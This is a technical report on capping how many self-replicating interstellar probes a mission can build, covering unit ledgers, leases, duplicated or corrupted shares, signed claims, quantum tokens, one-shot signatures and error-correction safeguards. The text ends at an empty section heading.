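When A's units expire, the parent knows that A can no longer use them, but not how many A used before the deadline. File leases avoid this problem because reading a file uses nothing up. Digital cash does not. Kahn, van Oordt and Zhu (2021), in *Best Before?*, studied money stored in a card or phone for use when the network is down. If lost money were refunded, a customer could spend the money, report the device lost and then spend the refund as well. The usual protection is to keep the money only in the device, so that anyone who loses the device also loses the money. In an online survey by Kahn and colleagues, about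 16 per cent of respondents had lost or damaged a payment card in the previous year.

Their remedy is an expiry date, after which any money that nobody has deposited automatically returns to the customer's bank account. A shopkeeper who accepts offline money must deposit it before that date or bear the loss, so the system never pays out twice. The parent of a silent probe cannot use this remedy, because an unreported ship may still exist after the deadline.

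The parent can still work out the most units A could have used. Suppose A received a million units with a 2,000-year lease, and no factory can build a ship in less than 500 years. Even if every new probe started building immediately, A's family could double only four times, from one probe to 16, using 15 units. After the lease ends, the parent can forfeit 15 units and reissue the other 999,985, provided that every descendant's lease ended by the same date.

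This result depends on the assumed building time. If a factory could build a ship in 250 years, the family could double eight times and use 255 units, so the parent would have reissued 240 too many. A first instalment of 15 units would still have let A build at the expected speed, and it would have limited the loss to 15 units without any assumption about clocks or factories. Under either arrangement, A eventually has to stop building if its parent dies.

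Kahn and colleagues found that setting an expiry date slightly too late does little harm, while setting it too early does a great deal. The same is probably true of leases for probes. A lease shorter than the travel time of the message granting it expires before the probe can use it, whereas an extra century only delays the reissue of its units.

A probe with a fast clock might reuse units before they have expired. *Exo-Leasing* (Shrira, Tian and Terry, 2008) describes a system in which travelling salespeople reserve stock and can split their reservations with colleagues while out of contact with the office. A colleague's computer with a fast clock might treat a valid reservation as expired, so the system releases the stock only after that computer has received a message from the central server dated after the expiry. Probes could similarly wait for a signal from the issuer of the lease dated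 after the lease expires.

### A ledger for every unit

Zhu and Wang combine all these cases in one equation:

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + used + forfeited = issued.

Available units are ready for use. Reserved units are set aside for a build that has not begun, and uncertain units belong to a build that may have begun. The table tracks the 15 units of a mission with a cap of 16. It also counts a silent probe's whole share as uncertain, because the probe may have used any part of it.

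| Event | Available | In transit | Reserved | Uncertain | Used | Forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first probe leaves home | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It reserves a unit for a child | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Construction begins | 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The factory completes the child | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The parent seals 7 units for the child | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
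| The child accepts them | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The child falls silent | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| The parent forfeits the child's share | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Every row adds up to 15 because each event only moves units from one column to another. In the last row, at least two probes exist or have existed, the parent and the child. There may be as many as nine if the child used all 7 of its units before or after it fell silent. If the parent also uses its own 7, the total can reach at most 16.

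A ledger can balance and still allow too many probes. If the parent refunded the 7 uncertain units to itself, it would have 14 available units and 1 used unit, which still add up to 15. But if the child was alive, the family could build 23 probes, as many as when a handoff adds units before subtracting them. Zhu and Wang therefore also require every real action to correspond to its own unit in the uncertain, used or forfeited column. Their rules let a unit return from uncertain to available only with proof that nobody used it or can use it later.

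Each probe can keep a record of the units it has received and, separately, those its children have accepted, so no probe has to see the whole ledger.

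## Duplicated shares

A duplicated share can push the mission over its cap, while losing one only leaves it short. Shares are easy to duplicate because each is only a stored number, and building a probe already involves copying the parent's memory. The share has to be transferred rather than copied, so the parent must subtract whatever it gives the new probe from its own share.

### How a share comes to exist twice

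Suppose a mission has a cap of 16, so its first probe starts with 15 units. Radiation damages stored data over centuries, so the probe keeps backups. It backs up its whole memory, builds a child, gives the child 7 units and keeps 7. Its memory then fails, and restoring the backup gives it 15 units again. The child still has its 7, so the total can reach 24. The extra 8 are the unit the probe used to build the child and the 7 it gave away.

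Restoring a backup can also undo the protection against repeated messages. The transfer numbers in the last section stop a child from accepting the same units twice, but only while the child keeps a record of the numbers it has used. If it restores a backup from before a transfer, the certificate for that transfer will work again.

Copying a memory image can also duplicate shares. The quickest way to set up a child probe's computer is to copy everything in the parent's, including its unused units. If the first probe does this after using one unit, both probes have 14 units, and the total can reach 30.

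Someone could also duplicate units on purpose. For example, a faction of the makers that wants more probes than the others agreed to could program a parent to give the same 7 units to two children and send them in opposite directions. *S-money* (Kent, 2018) describes the same fraud with digital cash. A bank issues a secret string of data worth a fixed sum, and the user copies it and has two agents present it in different places. If the places are so far apart that no signal could pass between the two presentations, neither of the bank's clerks can know about the other presentation, so both pay. The clerks could check with each other before paying, but this would take about twice the time a signal needs to cross the network. Kent considers that too slow for fast global markets, let alone interstellar ones.

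### One copy, random copies and inherited copying

How far the total can rise depends mainly on whether the duplication happens once, at random or in every generation. No published study models this for probes, so the following figures are this report's own calculations.

If an accident duplicates a share of b units once, the number of probes plus unspent units rises from B to B + b. Later builds leave that sum unchanged, so the number of probes can't exceed B + b. With a cap of 137 billion, duplicating the first child's share could add 69 billion probes, as many as reissuing that share by mistake. Duplicating a share of 3 units could add only 3 probes.

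Now suppose that each handoff has an independent chance p of duplicating the child's share. By the same reasoning as for lost shares, duplication under equal division enlarges the budget by an average factor of 1 + p/2 in each doubling. After G doublings, the expected total is

B × (1 + p/2)^G.

| Chance that a handoff duplicates the share | Expected total, cap of about a million (G = 20) | Expected total, cap of 137 billion (G = 37) |
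|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.01 × cap | 1.02 × cap |
| 1% | 1.10 × cap | 1.20 × cap |
| 5% | 1.64 × cap | 2.49 × cap |
| 10% | 2.65 × cap | 6.08 × cap |

The formula gives a result that is too high by a factor of about 1 + p, because the last handoffs carry few units or none. For p = 1 per cent and 37 doublings, the exact excess is 19 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the table.

Lost shares offset some of this growth. If 5 per cent of handoffs fail and 1 per cent duplicate the share, the average mission reaches only about 47 per cent of the larger cap. Individual missions can still exceed the cap, and when losses are negligible, one duplicated unit is enough to do so. A mission of about a million probes includes roughly 524,000 handoffs that carry at least one unit. To keep the chance of any duplication under 1 per cent, p, the chance of duplication per handoff, must be below about one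 in 50 million.

An inherited fault is far worse. Suppose every probe in a family correctly subtracts one unit for each child, but then leaves the whole remainder with both parent and child. A probe with b units becomes two probes with b − 1 each, then four with b − 2, and so on until there are 2^b probes with no units left. A budget of 15 units, which should allow 16 probes, produces 32,768. A faulty probe with 37 units could become 137 billion probes.

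The faulty family and a healthy one both double in each round, but the faulty one continues for longer. With 15 units, a healthy family stops after four rounds and the faulty one after 15, so a population count would not reveal the fault during the first four rounds. In effect, the fault turns the budget into Ellery's generation counter with one offspring per generation and a limit of 15 generations, although a cap of 16 probes needs a limit of four.

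### Comparing signed counts

Designers of delay-tolerant networks also have to deal with machines that exceed a quota unobserved. A misbehaving phone can flood such a network with messages or copies, using up other nodes' storage and their brief chances to communicate. In *To lie or to comply* (2013), Li, Gao, Zhu and Cao limit how many packets each node may create in a given period and how many copies it may make of each packet. No central station can count the packets and copies, so each node counts its own and reports the count to whichever node receives the packet. Li and colleagues call this method claim-carry-and-check.

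Suppose the limit is three packets. A node signs its packets as numbers 1, 2 and 3, and receivers reject any higher number. By the pigeonhole principle, a node can get a fourth packet accepted only by reusing a number, for example 3. The receivers keep these signed claims as they move around. When two nodes meet carrying different packets that the same sender signed as number 3, the two signatures prove that the sender cheated.

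Finding the proof depends on whether the right nodes meet. Li and colleagues calculated the probability of detection and tested the scheme in simulations based on recorded movements. People carrying phones around a town meet often, but probes fly apart and may never meet.

A replication budget needs a slightly fuller claim that records the amount handed over as well as the number of handoffs. The parent could sign a statement such as "handoff 1: started with 15 units, used 1, gave 7, kept 7". Its next statement would have to start with 7. To give a second child 7 units too, it would have to sign another statement that starts with 15, which would conflict with the first. If each probe also carries its ancestors' statements, any descendant of one child could expose the fraud by comparing records with any descendant of the other.

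Probes can do this without meeting by broadcasting their statements by radio. Suppose the two children land on opposite sides of their parent, each ten light-years from it, and broadcast on arrival. Each learns of the conflict 20 years later. Freitas's SEED needs about 1,000 years to produce its first ship, so neither child will have used any of its units by then. They could both give up the disputed units, or the one with the lower serial number could keep them.

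A cheat would do better to send the children far apart, so that comparing their shares takes longer. Freitas's probes spread at just under 1 per cent of light speed, so each child's descendants advance about nine light-years for every 1,000 years the comparison takes.

| Distance between the two children | Delay before they can compare claims | Distance each child's descendants may have spread | Stars within that distance |
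|---|---|---|---|
| 20 light-years | 20 years | None built yet | – |
| 1,000 light-years | 1,000 years | First ship just leaving | – |
| 10,000 light-years | 10,000 years | About 90 light-years | About 12,000 |
| 100,000 light-years | 100,000 years | About 900 light-years | About 12 million |

The last column uses the density of stars near the Sun. The number of extra probes also can't exceed the number of duplicated units, unless the descendants duplicate units too.

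The method has a more basic weakness against deliberate cheating. In a phone network, the receivers belong to other people, who have no reason to hide a false claim. A parent probe, however, builds its child and installs the child's software, so a dishonest parent can build a child that never broadcasts its statement. Comparing claims should therefore catch accidental duplication, such as from a restored backup, much more reliably than deliberate duplication by a family of probes. Even when the comparison reveals a duplicated share, the extra probes may already exist.

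### Counters that cannot run backwards

A better safeguard against backups is a counter that hardware can change in only one direction, for example by burning out a fuse each time. The probe advances the counter whenever its budget changes and stores the new reading with the new balance. A restored backup contains an older reading that doesn't match the counter, which shows that the balance is out of date. Unless the probe has a newer record, it has to treat its units as forfeited. The memory cells that Ellery's machine removes from itself have the same advantage, since restoring the data doesn't put the cells back.

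Offline digital cash, such as Fathi and Rahimi's, relies on similar hardware. A bank that doubts its chips can limit how much money each one holds and require it to reconnect periodically. A probe's makers could likewise keep shares small. But small shares bring back the delays of sending units in instalments, and reconnecting with home may take thousands of years.

Unlike a bank's customers, who don't manufacture their own payment chips, a self-replicating probe has to make the secure chip for its child. A factory that can make one chip with a given secret key can make two. The chip also protects the cap only if the factory can't run without the chip's permission, and a factory able to build a whole spacecraft could presumably build a controller that ignores the chip. Every kind of token has this second limitation, even though tokens can stop a probe from presenting the same permission twice.

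### Physical tokens

The makers could represent each share as a supply of small objects instead of data, and design the factory to use up one for each new probe. When a parent gives one of these tokens to its child, the parent no longer has it. A backup can't restore it, and an interrupted handoff can't leave it in two places.

A million one-gram tokens would weigh a tonne, a small addition to Freitas's 443-ton SEED package. For a cap of 137 billion, even milligram tokens would weigh 137 tonnes in total. Tokens would also have to travel by ship, so a parent could no longer radio a share to a child after the child landed, and an interior region would have to ship its surplus tokens to the frontier.

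The probes must also be unable to make tokens themselves. The supply of plutonium mentioned earlier might work, but it decays within centuries. *Practical quantum tokens* (Kukharchyk, Boche and colleagues, 2026) discusses another candidate, the physically unclonable function, which is an object whose internal structure is too irregular for anyone to realistically reproduce. A device sends the object a signal and compares its response with a record. But Kukharchyk and colleagues point out that its security depends on nobody knowing that structure, which somebody could in theory discover. A probe that can build spacecraft from rock, and has centuries to study the object, would be unusually capable of copying it.

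### Quantum tokens and their storage times

Quantum physics allows a token that nobody can copy, however capable the factory. Around 1970, the physicist Stephen Wiesner proposed banknotes that contain quantum states, such as the polarization of single photons. For each photon, the bank secretly chooses a bit and one of two ways to encode it. Measuring a photon in the right encoding reveals the bit, but using the wrong one gives a random result and destroys the original state. The no-cloning theorem rules out copying an unknown state without measuring it.

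A forger could guess the encoding of each photon, measure it and prepare two replacements. Half the guesses are right, and both replacements then pass the bank's test. After a wrong guess, each replacement has a one-in-two chance of passing, so both pass a quarter of the time. The chance that both pass is therefore 5/8 for one photon and about 4 in 10^21 for 100 photons.

Only the bank can check Wiesner's notes, because only the bank knows the encodings. If each factory knew them too, it could make new notes. Probes would therefore need public-key quantum money. According to *Toward multi-purpose quantum communication networks* (2026), anyone with a quantum computer can check this kind of money without the issuer's secret.

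Storage is the main obstacle. In *Quantum cryptography integrating an optical quantum memory*, Mamann, Nieddu and colleagues (2025) carried out Wiesner's scheme with a real storage step for the first time. They encoded the bits in weak pulses of light, stored them in a cloud of laser-cooled caesium atoms and measured them after one microsecond. The memory returned 77 per cent of the light, and with an average of one photon per pulse the error rate was 0.78 per cent, well within the secure range. They calculated that the token would have stayed secure for up to 6 microseconds.

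Mamann and colleagues also found that the scheme can't be secure if the memory returns less than half of the light, because a cheat could then divide the photons between two tokens and blame the missing ones on the memory. In practice, the tokens would have to travel aboard the ship rather than by laser, since a receiver light-years away would collect only a tiny fraction of the photons.

At 12 per cent of light speed, a flight of ten light-years takes 83 years. The table compares this with the storage times physicists have reported.

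| What the experiment preserved | Reported time | How many times longer an 83-year flight is |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum money in caesium atoms | 6 microseconds (calculated) | 440 trillion |
| Light at the single-photon level in a europium-doped crystal | 27.6 seconds | 95 million |
| Stronger light in a europium-doped crystal | 53 minutes | 830,000 |
| Quantum state of a pair of trapped ions | 10.5 hours (extrapolated) | 70,000 |
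| Nuclear spins in a europium-doped crystal | Up to 18 hours | 41,000 |

These times measure different things. Sa, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-lived quantum memories with rare-earth ions doped in crystals*, distinguish how long the atoms' nuclear spins keep their quantum phase, how long the crystal can store a light signal, and how long it can store a signal as weak as a single photon. A token made of photons depends on the last of these, which is by far the shortest. Long storage requires many radio pulses to protect the spins, and noise from those pulses can make a single photon undetectable. The crystal's 27.6 seconds is still more than 60 times the previous record for quantum storage.

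The record coherence time for nuclear spins has risen quickly. Sa and colleagues cite 6 hours, from a 2015 experiment. Wang, Ren and colleagues reported more than 10 hours in *Nuclear Spins in a Solid Exceeding 10-Hour Coherence Times*, and Kukharchyk and colleagues cite 18 hours. The crystals that hold these spins need strong magnets and temperatures of about 2 degrees above absolute zero, slightly colder than interstellar space, so a probe would have to keep its refrigerator running for the whole flight.

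In *Beyond-Ten-Hour Coherence in a Decoherence-Free Trapped-Ion Clock Qubit*, Pi, Liu and colleagues (2026) stored information in the difference between two ytterbium ions, so that a magnetic disturbance affecting both equally did no harm. The signal weakened by about 4 per cent in 1,600 seconds, from which they estimated a lifetime of 10.5 hours, give or take three. The main remaining problem was that the ions occasionally swapped places in a slightly uneven magnetic field. Pi and colleagues think colder equipment and better shielding could extend storage to months or longer. In theory, spontaneous emission would not limit storage for millions of years.

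A token becomes insecure well before its quantum state has faded completely. *Quantum-Memory Forensics for Tampered Quantum Seals* (2026) estimates that a simple quantum vault could use about 36 per cent of the reported lifetime, or about two hours out of six. At that ratio, an 83-year flight would need a lifetime of about 230 years. Many units would have to last much longer, because they pass through several probes before one uses them. With a thousand years at each star, 37 doublings take at least 40,000 years, requiring a lifetime of more than 110,000 years. That is within the theoretical limit for trapped ions but about 90 million times longer than Pi and colleagues' estimate.

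Some designers avoid storing tokens for long. *Quantum banking system for secure cash withdrawal* (2026) proposes a bank card whose terminal creates a token on the bank's instructions when the customer needs it. A probe using this scheme would have to ask the issuer before each build, with all the delays of a central station.

### S-money for distant places

Kent's S-money prevents anyone from spending the same money in two places, and it does not need quantum storage. In its simplest form, the user must tell the bank's local agent where the token will go next. That agent informs the agent at the next location, who accepts the token only after receiving this notice. Because each agent approves only one next location, the token has only one valid path. A handoff between probes works in much the same way, except no independent agent confirms it.

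More flexible versions let the user delay choosing between distant places. *Experimental practical quantum tokens with transaction time advantage* (Jiang, Kent and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of one with two sites. The bank sends photons in Wiesner's two encodings. The user immediately measures them all in one encoding and stores the results as ordinary data. Later, the user sends the bank one bit that determines which encoding the bank checks at each site. At the chosen site, the bank checks the photons it sent in the encoding the user measured, so the results match its records. At the other site, it checks the photons it sent in the other encoding, for which the user has only random results. The bank can't tell from the bit which site the user has chosen, because it doesn't know which encoding the user measured.

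Two sites in the city of Jinan were linked by 2.77 kilometres of fibre. Each token used 10,048 photons, and the chance of spending the same token at both sites was at most about one in 180 million. A transaction took 15.3 microseconds, and checking with the other site would have added 12.3 microseconds. In effect, the token saved one of the two fibre crossings that a check needs. Between stars 1,000 light-years apart, the same saving would reduce a wait of about 2,000 years to about 1,000.

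The stored results are ordinary data, so they could survive an interstellar flight as well as the probe's other records do. But S-money works only if the possible places of payment are fixed in advance and the issuer has an agent at each. At an unexplored star, the only possible agent is the new probe. S-money might help settled regions postpone deciding where to use a shared unit, but it offers little protection at the frontier, where most of the building happens.

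### Keys that sign only once

One-shot signatures come closest to what a handoff requires. Anyone with a quantum computer can create a quantum signing key together with a public key made of ordinary data. The signing key can sign any one message, and signing destroys the key. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), anyone can check the signature with an ordinary computer. Amos, Georgiou, Kiayias and Zhandry defined the idea in 2020, and Shmueli and Zhandry published the first construction in 2025 (*A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme*, 2025).

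For probes, each share could belong to one such key. Suppose a parent has 14 units left after building a child. The child lands, creates a key and radios the public half to the parent. The parent creates a new key and signs one message with its old key, assigning 7 units to the child's key and 7 to its own new one. It can't sign a second message that gives the same units to another child, because the old key no longer exists, and neither a restored backup nor a copied memory image contains it. The child's factory can check the chain of signatures back to the home world.

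No quantum state has to travel between the stars in this arrangement, but the parent must keep a working signing key for centuries. Before each key decays, the parent could use it to transfer the units to a fresh one. If a key lasted two hours, an 83-year wait would require about 365,000 transfers. *Quantum Key Exchange from Public Quantum Money* (2026) already uses one-shot signatures to sign other public keys, although for a different purpose. If one transfer failed, the parent would lose its share, leaving the mission with fewer units than planned but not breaking the cap.

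One-shot signatures need hardware far beyond anything available. In Shmueli and Zhandry's construction, the number of qubits in a signing key grows as the twelfth power of the security parameter, which sets how hard the scheme is to break. At a typical value of 128, a key would need about 2 × 10^25 qubits, leaving out constant factors. *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* aims to reduce these sizes. Unlike Wiesner's money, one-shot signatures depend on certain mathematical problems being too hard even for quantum computers, and those problems would have to stay hard for as long as probes had units left to spend.

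Signing keys that the holder can verifiably delete, described in *Revocable Quantum Digital Signatures* (2023), could help with lost shares. A probe with a working transmitter could delete such a key to prove that it had given up its share, and its parent could then safely reissue the units.

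## Corrupted shares and inherited faults

A probe can break the cap even if nobody copies its share. Radiation may change the number of units in its memory, or a copying error may damage the part of the design that reads that number, subtracts from it or stops at zero. An incorrect share allows only a limited number of extra probes, but a damaged design may allow any number because offspring inherit it.

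### When the number is wrong

Computers store whole numbers as rows of bits worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so flipping bit k, counting from zero, changes a share by 2^k. In a four-bit memory, a share of 7 units is stored as 0111. If one of the 1s flips, the probe loses up to 4 units and the mission ends with fewer probes than planned. If the 0 flips, the share becomes 15 and the total can reach eight more than the cap. Later builds do not add to this excess, as is also true when an accident duplicates a share once.

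Storing a number in more bits than it needs greatly increases the largest error a single flipped bit can cause. Present-day computers usually store numbers in 64 bits, and flipping the highest bit from 0 to 1 would add about 9 × 10^18 units, or 67 million times a cap of 137 billion. With 37 bits, just enough to hold that cap, a flip could add at most about 69 billion.

The youngest probes pose most of the danger. Under equal division, half of all probes never receive any units, so their memories hold only zeros and any flipped bit raises the count. In a 37-bit memory, a flip would give such a probe 3.7 billion units on average. The makers could prevent this by having parent and child each discard one bit of memory at every handoff, since half a share takes one bit fewer to store. The last probes would then have no bits left to flip. Ellery's shrinking tail of memory cells has the same advantage.

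Storing extra copies of a share also helps, and at 37 bits each they take up almost no memory. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, suggest keeping several copies of a generation counter and using the value that most of them hold, as spacecraft do for other critical functions.

### When the design is wrong

A machine built on von Neumann's scheme copies its description without interpreting it, as Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains, so it copies any errors too. An altered description produces an altered child, which passes the same alteration to its own children. If the alteration removes the instruction to stop building when a machine's share reaches zero, the altered child and its descendants can build without limit.

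If probes in every generation fail to subtract one unit for each child, they never run out of units. This fault is more severe than the inherited fault in the last section, where the probes kept subtracting and eventually ran out.

A fault in one parent's hardware does not pass to its children if the parent's description is still correct. Suppose a counter sticks at 7 units. The parent gives each child 3 units, and by Freitas's estimate it can build nine children before it wears out. The children count correctly, so each child and its descendants make up four probes. Including the parent, the total is 37 instead of 8, and the fault ends when the parent wears out.

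Some hardware faults could still be passed on. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, discuss heritable information that bypasses the manufacturing instructions. For example, if a factory used its own parts as gauges, a part that was slightly too long would lead it to make others too long, even though the blueprint gave the right length.

Replication does not remove a fault in the budget check, because a factory can build without a working check. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) describes 32-byte programs that copy themselves with an instruction that duplicates all 32 bytes. The instruction copies the bytes at the end as faithfully as the rest, even though they play no part in copying. Probes would inherit a damaged budget check just as easily, and those that did would leave more descendants than probes that stopped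 on time.

### What a chain of signatures proves

A digital signature can reveal a corrupted share. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the home world signs the first probe's share and a bit later flips, the share will no longer match the signature.

The probes cannot carry the home world's secret key, because then any of them could grant itself more units. Each probe needs its own key. A parent signs a statement giving its child's public key and share, and the child stores it with the chain of earlier statements going back to the home world. Before building, the child's factory checks that every signature is valid and that no ancestor gave away more than it had. After 37 doublings, the chain has at most 37 statements and takes up a few kilobytes with today's common signature methods.

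The chain proves that the child's units came from the original budget, but not that the parent gave them to nobody else. If a parent signs the same 7 units over to two children, both chains pass every check, because neither records the transfer to the other child. The makers would still need the safeguards against duplication described in the last section.

The makers could also number the units. With a cap of 16, the first probe starts with units 1 to 15. It uses unit 1 to build a child, gives the child units 9 to 15 and keeps 2 to 8. Each new probe takes the number of the unit used to build it, so two probes with the same number prove that somebody used a unit twice. Numbers above 15 are obviously invalid.

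Numbering alone does not catch every error. One flipped bit can change the child's first number from 9 to 8, so that the parent's and child's ranges both include unit 8. A signature on the range would expose the change. But neither numbers nor signatures can limit a factory that no longer checks them.

### Designs that stop working when altered

Wiley's checksum is meant to stop an altered probe from ever working. A checksum of c bits misses a random change with probability 1/2^c. If 1 per cent of 100 billion copies contained an error, a 32-bit checksum would have about a 21 per cent chance of missing at least one. With 128 bits, the chance would be about 3 in 10^30. A long checksum is therefore easily good enough, as long as the probe still performs the check and acts on the result.

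Encryption can prevent a replicator from being built from a corrupted blueprint without a separate decision to reject it. The Foresight Institute's guidelines for molecular nanotechnology, published in 2000, recommend encrypting a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error randomizes it. When the factory decrypts the blueprint, it gets gibberish that it cannot build from. Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft the guidelines, list the rule alongside others that discourage evolution and require an audit trail.

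A probe's makers could extend this by calculating the decryption key from the budget program. Changing one bit of the program would change the key and make the rest of the blueprint unreadable. An error could still occur after decryption, while the factory was using the blueprint, and produce a faulty child. But the child would also receive the encrypted original, so its own children should be normal if its factory still worked properly.

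Ellery and Eiben consider a more general version, in which every possible mutation leaves the machine unable to replicate. They compare such a machine to a mule, which is usually sterile. As evidence that a self-replicator need not be able to evolve, they cite experiments in Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) reports only 170 self-replicators among 3 billion random sequences, or about one in 18 million. Working designs could be much more common among slight variations of a design that already works than among random sequences.

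The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, cited in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, asks whether anyone has checked a design against its probable mutations. Testing every one-bit change to a billion-bit blueprint would take a billion simulations, which seems feasible, but testing every pair of changes would take 500 million billion.

### The reliability a galaxy-wide mission needs

Let p be the chance that one copying event creates a working probe that ignores the limit and passes this fault to its offspring. If N copying events are independent, the chance of at least one such escape is

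1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each copying event has a probability p of introducing a dangerous fault, the risk of at least one such fault in N events is about N × p, as long as that risk is small. A mission of 100 billion probes has about 10^11 copying events, so keeping the risk to 1 per cent requires a p of about 10^-13, or one in 10 trillion.

| Chance of escape per copying event (p) | Risk for a million probes | Risk for 100 billion probes |
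|---|---|---|
| 10^-8 | 1% | Almost certain |
| 10^-11 | 0.001% | 63% |
| 10^-12 | 0.0001% | 9.5% |
| 10^-13 | 0.00001% | 1% |

Ellery and Eiben say that space systems routinely achieve one error per billion bits and that one per 10^15 would be desirable. Suppose the budget program has 10,000 bits and, pessimistically, that changing any one of them causes an escape. Even at one error per 10^15 bits, p would be 10^-11 and the mission would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one escape.

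Error correction can close this gap. If each of five copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error in a given bit, the majority is wrong only when at least three copies fail. The chance of that is about 10 × (10^-6)^3, or 10^-17. For 10,000 bits, p is then 10^-13, which is what the mission requires. The probe would also have to compare and repair the copies often enough to keep errors from building up over the centuries.

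Five copies of the whole blueprint would be more of a burden. Ellery proposes read-only memory made of woven wire, which is very reliable but stores only 2.5 million bits per cubic metre. A billion-bit blueprint would fill 400 cubic metres, and five copies would fill 2,000. Ellery and Eiben also describe more efficient codes, such as the Reed–Solomon codes used in spacecraft communications, which add check symbols instead of repeating the whole message. Codes can be nested inside one another to reach almost any error rate, but this takes more memory.

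A participant in an online forum discussion, *nature abhors an immutable replicator usually*, argues that deep enough codes would probably prevent any errors "before the end of the universe". That is plausible for stored data, but a probe also has to build the machines that read and correct the data. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) discusses the same difficulty in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to shared rules. If the rules sometimes fail, a replicator in the grid should have to correct its own errors rather than rely on the grid to correct them everywhere. A probe also has no reliable outside computer to correct its errors.

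The makers could not confirm that p was as low as 10^-13 by testing complete replications. To be 95 per cent confident that it was no higher, they would need about 30 trillion replications without an escape, 300 times as many as in the mission.

### Independent layers and shared causes

They could instead test several safeguards separately. Suppose one copy in ten had a fault that would remove the limit, and four safeguards each missed one such fault in 1,000. If the misses were independent, p would be 0.1 × (1/1,000)^4, or 10^-13. Testing each safeguard would take thousands of trials rather than trillions.

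Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, says that layers of redundant controls can make replicators "arbitrarily safe". The examples are machines that receive their building instructions by broadcast and machines that depend on a substance not found in nature. Both need an outside supply, which is hard to arrange for a probe a thousand light-years from home. Ellery and Eiben proposed safeguards for lunar replicators, but Ellery concludes that only the error-correcting codes would suit an interstellar probe, because cutting off centrally supplied materials would not work.

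The multiplication also fails if one cause can defeat several safeguards at once. In the example above, suppose a single event disables all four safeguards one time in a million. It might be a fault in the computer that runs them or a mistake their designers made in all four. Then p cannot be lower than 0.1 × 10^-6, or 10^-7, and a mission with 100 billion copying events would have about 10,000 escapes on average. A fifth safeguard on the same computer would not help.

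Inheritance also connects the layers, because a fault that disables one safeguard without affecting construction can pass unnoticed to later generations, where the others may fail one by one. Let u be the chance that one copying event disables a particular safeguard. If parents found and repaired every such fault, all four safeguards would have to fail in the same event, and the chance of that over 18 copying events is about 18u^4. If the faults accumulate, the chance is about (18u)^4, which is nearly 6,000 times higher. Each parent should therefore test every safeguard in the child separately and launch it only if all of them work.

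### Wiley's comparison with cancer

Wiley argued that biology already meets a stricter standard. A galactic mission needs about 100 billion replications, while a human body goes through about 10^16 cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, and many people never develop cancer. Wiley concluded that even without help from engineering, the risk of a runaway probe anywhere in the Galaxy should be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer.

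The arithmetic is right if every replication is as risky as a cell division. According to Ellery, cancer causes around 30 per cent of deaths in developed countries. Spread over 10^16 divisions, that is a risk of fatal cancer of about 4 × 10^-17 per division, nearly 3,000 times lower than the 10^-13 the mission requires. At that rate, the risk for the whole mission would be about four in a million.

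But a cell typically divides in about a day, while Freitas's probe takes a thousand years to produce its first offspring and is exposed to radiation and wear throughout. Marinko points out that repair systems age too, and that engineers have almost no data on machines more than about 50 years old. If risk depends on time instead of the number of replications, most of Wiley's advantage disappears. A body of 30 trillion cells accumulates about 2.4 × 10^15 cell-years in 80 years. A hundred billion probes that each work for a thousand years accumulate 10^14 probe-years, about one twenty-fourth as many. If a probe-year carried the same risk as a cell-year, the mission would have a 1.5 per cent chance of an escape, or about 7 per cent if each probe worked for 5,000 years.

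Cancer biology gives other reasons to doubt that the risk per event is constant. Within a species, larger and longer-lived individuals tend to get more cancer, but Ellery notes that this pattern does not hold between species, which is known as Peto's paradox. It suggests that large, long-lived species have evolved better protection for each cell. New probes would not have had that long period of trial and error. The paradox also suggests that risk per division can be reduced, which supports Wiley's view that good engineering could do better than biology.

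Ellery also describes cancer as a succession of mutations. When genes that repair DNA fail, mutation rates can rise 100 to 1,000 times, making later failures much more likely. Similarly, if a probe lost its error correction, its later copies would accumulate errors faster, and the p that its makers had calculated would no longer apply to them.

Wiley's strongest engineering evidence is computer memory, which recharges each bit thousands of times per second with very few uncorrected errors. This gives good reason to hope that probes could copy data reliably, but it shows little about whether they could build factories reliably. Wiley also expects advanced probes to be intelligent enough to recognize a dangerously abnormal child. Such an inspection would be a useful extra safeguard, unless the parent had the same fault or the fault appeared only after the child had left.

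### An extra counter and a stored virus

Ellery compares failure of the design's second counter to cancer. This counter could be as simple as a toggle switch. If the switch sticks, the machine may keep building children in the same generation, all with equally long tails.

In the human body, the main counter can also fail, because the enzyme telomerase can lengthen telomeres again. Reproductive cells need telomerase, but it is inactive in most other cells. According to Ellery, it is active in 85 to 90 per cent of human tumours, and most of the others lengthen their telomeres by copying from one chromosome to another. A probe's factory could do something similar, because equipment that builds a short tail for a child probe could also build a long one. Physically removing a cell from the tail protects against a faulty number but not against a factory that replaces the missing cell.

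As a last resort, Ellery proposes storing a computer virus in the machine's memory. If the machine begins a third child in one generation, the virus activates and disables the neural networks that control the machine. It changes the networks so that they only output their own connection strengths, which makes them useless for building. Ellery first considered setting all the connections to zero, so that the factory would print circuits with broken links, but decided against it because thin metal whiskers sometimes grow on electronic parts and might bridge the gaps.

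For a probe with a budget, the virus's trigger could be an attempt to build with no units left. The virus would need its own way of detecting this, because a broken unit counter that always read 7 would never set it off. The virus could also decay unnoticed, since a probe can replicate without a working one. Parents could test the detector without releasing the virus, or release the virus in a spare computer that did not control the factory.

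A virus that activated by mistake would waste units, like any other accident that disables a probe, but keep the mission under its cap.

### Lineages that wear out

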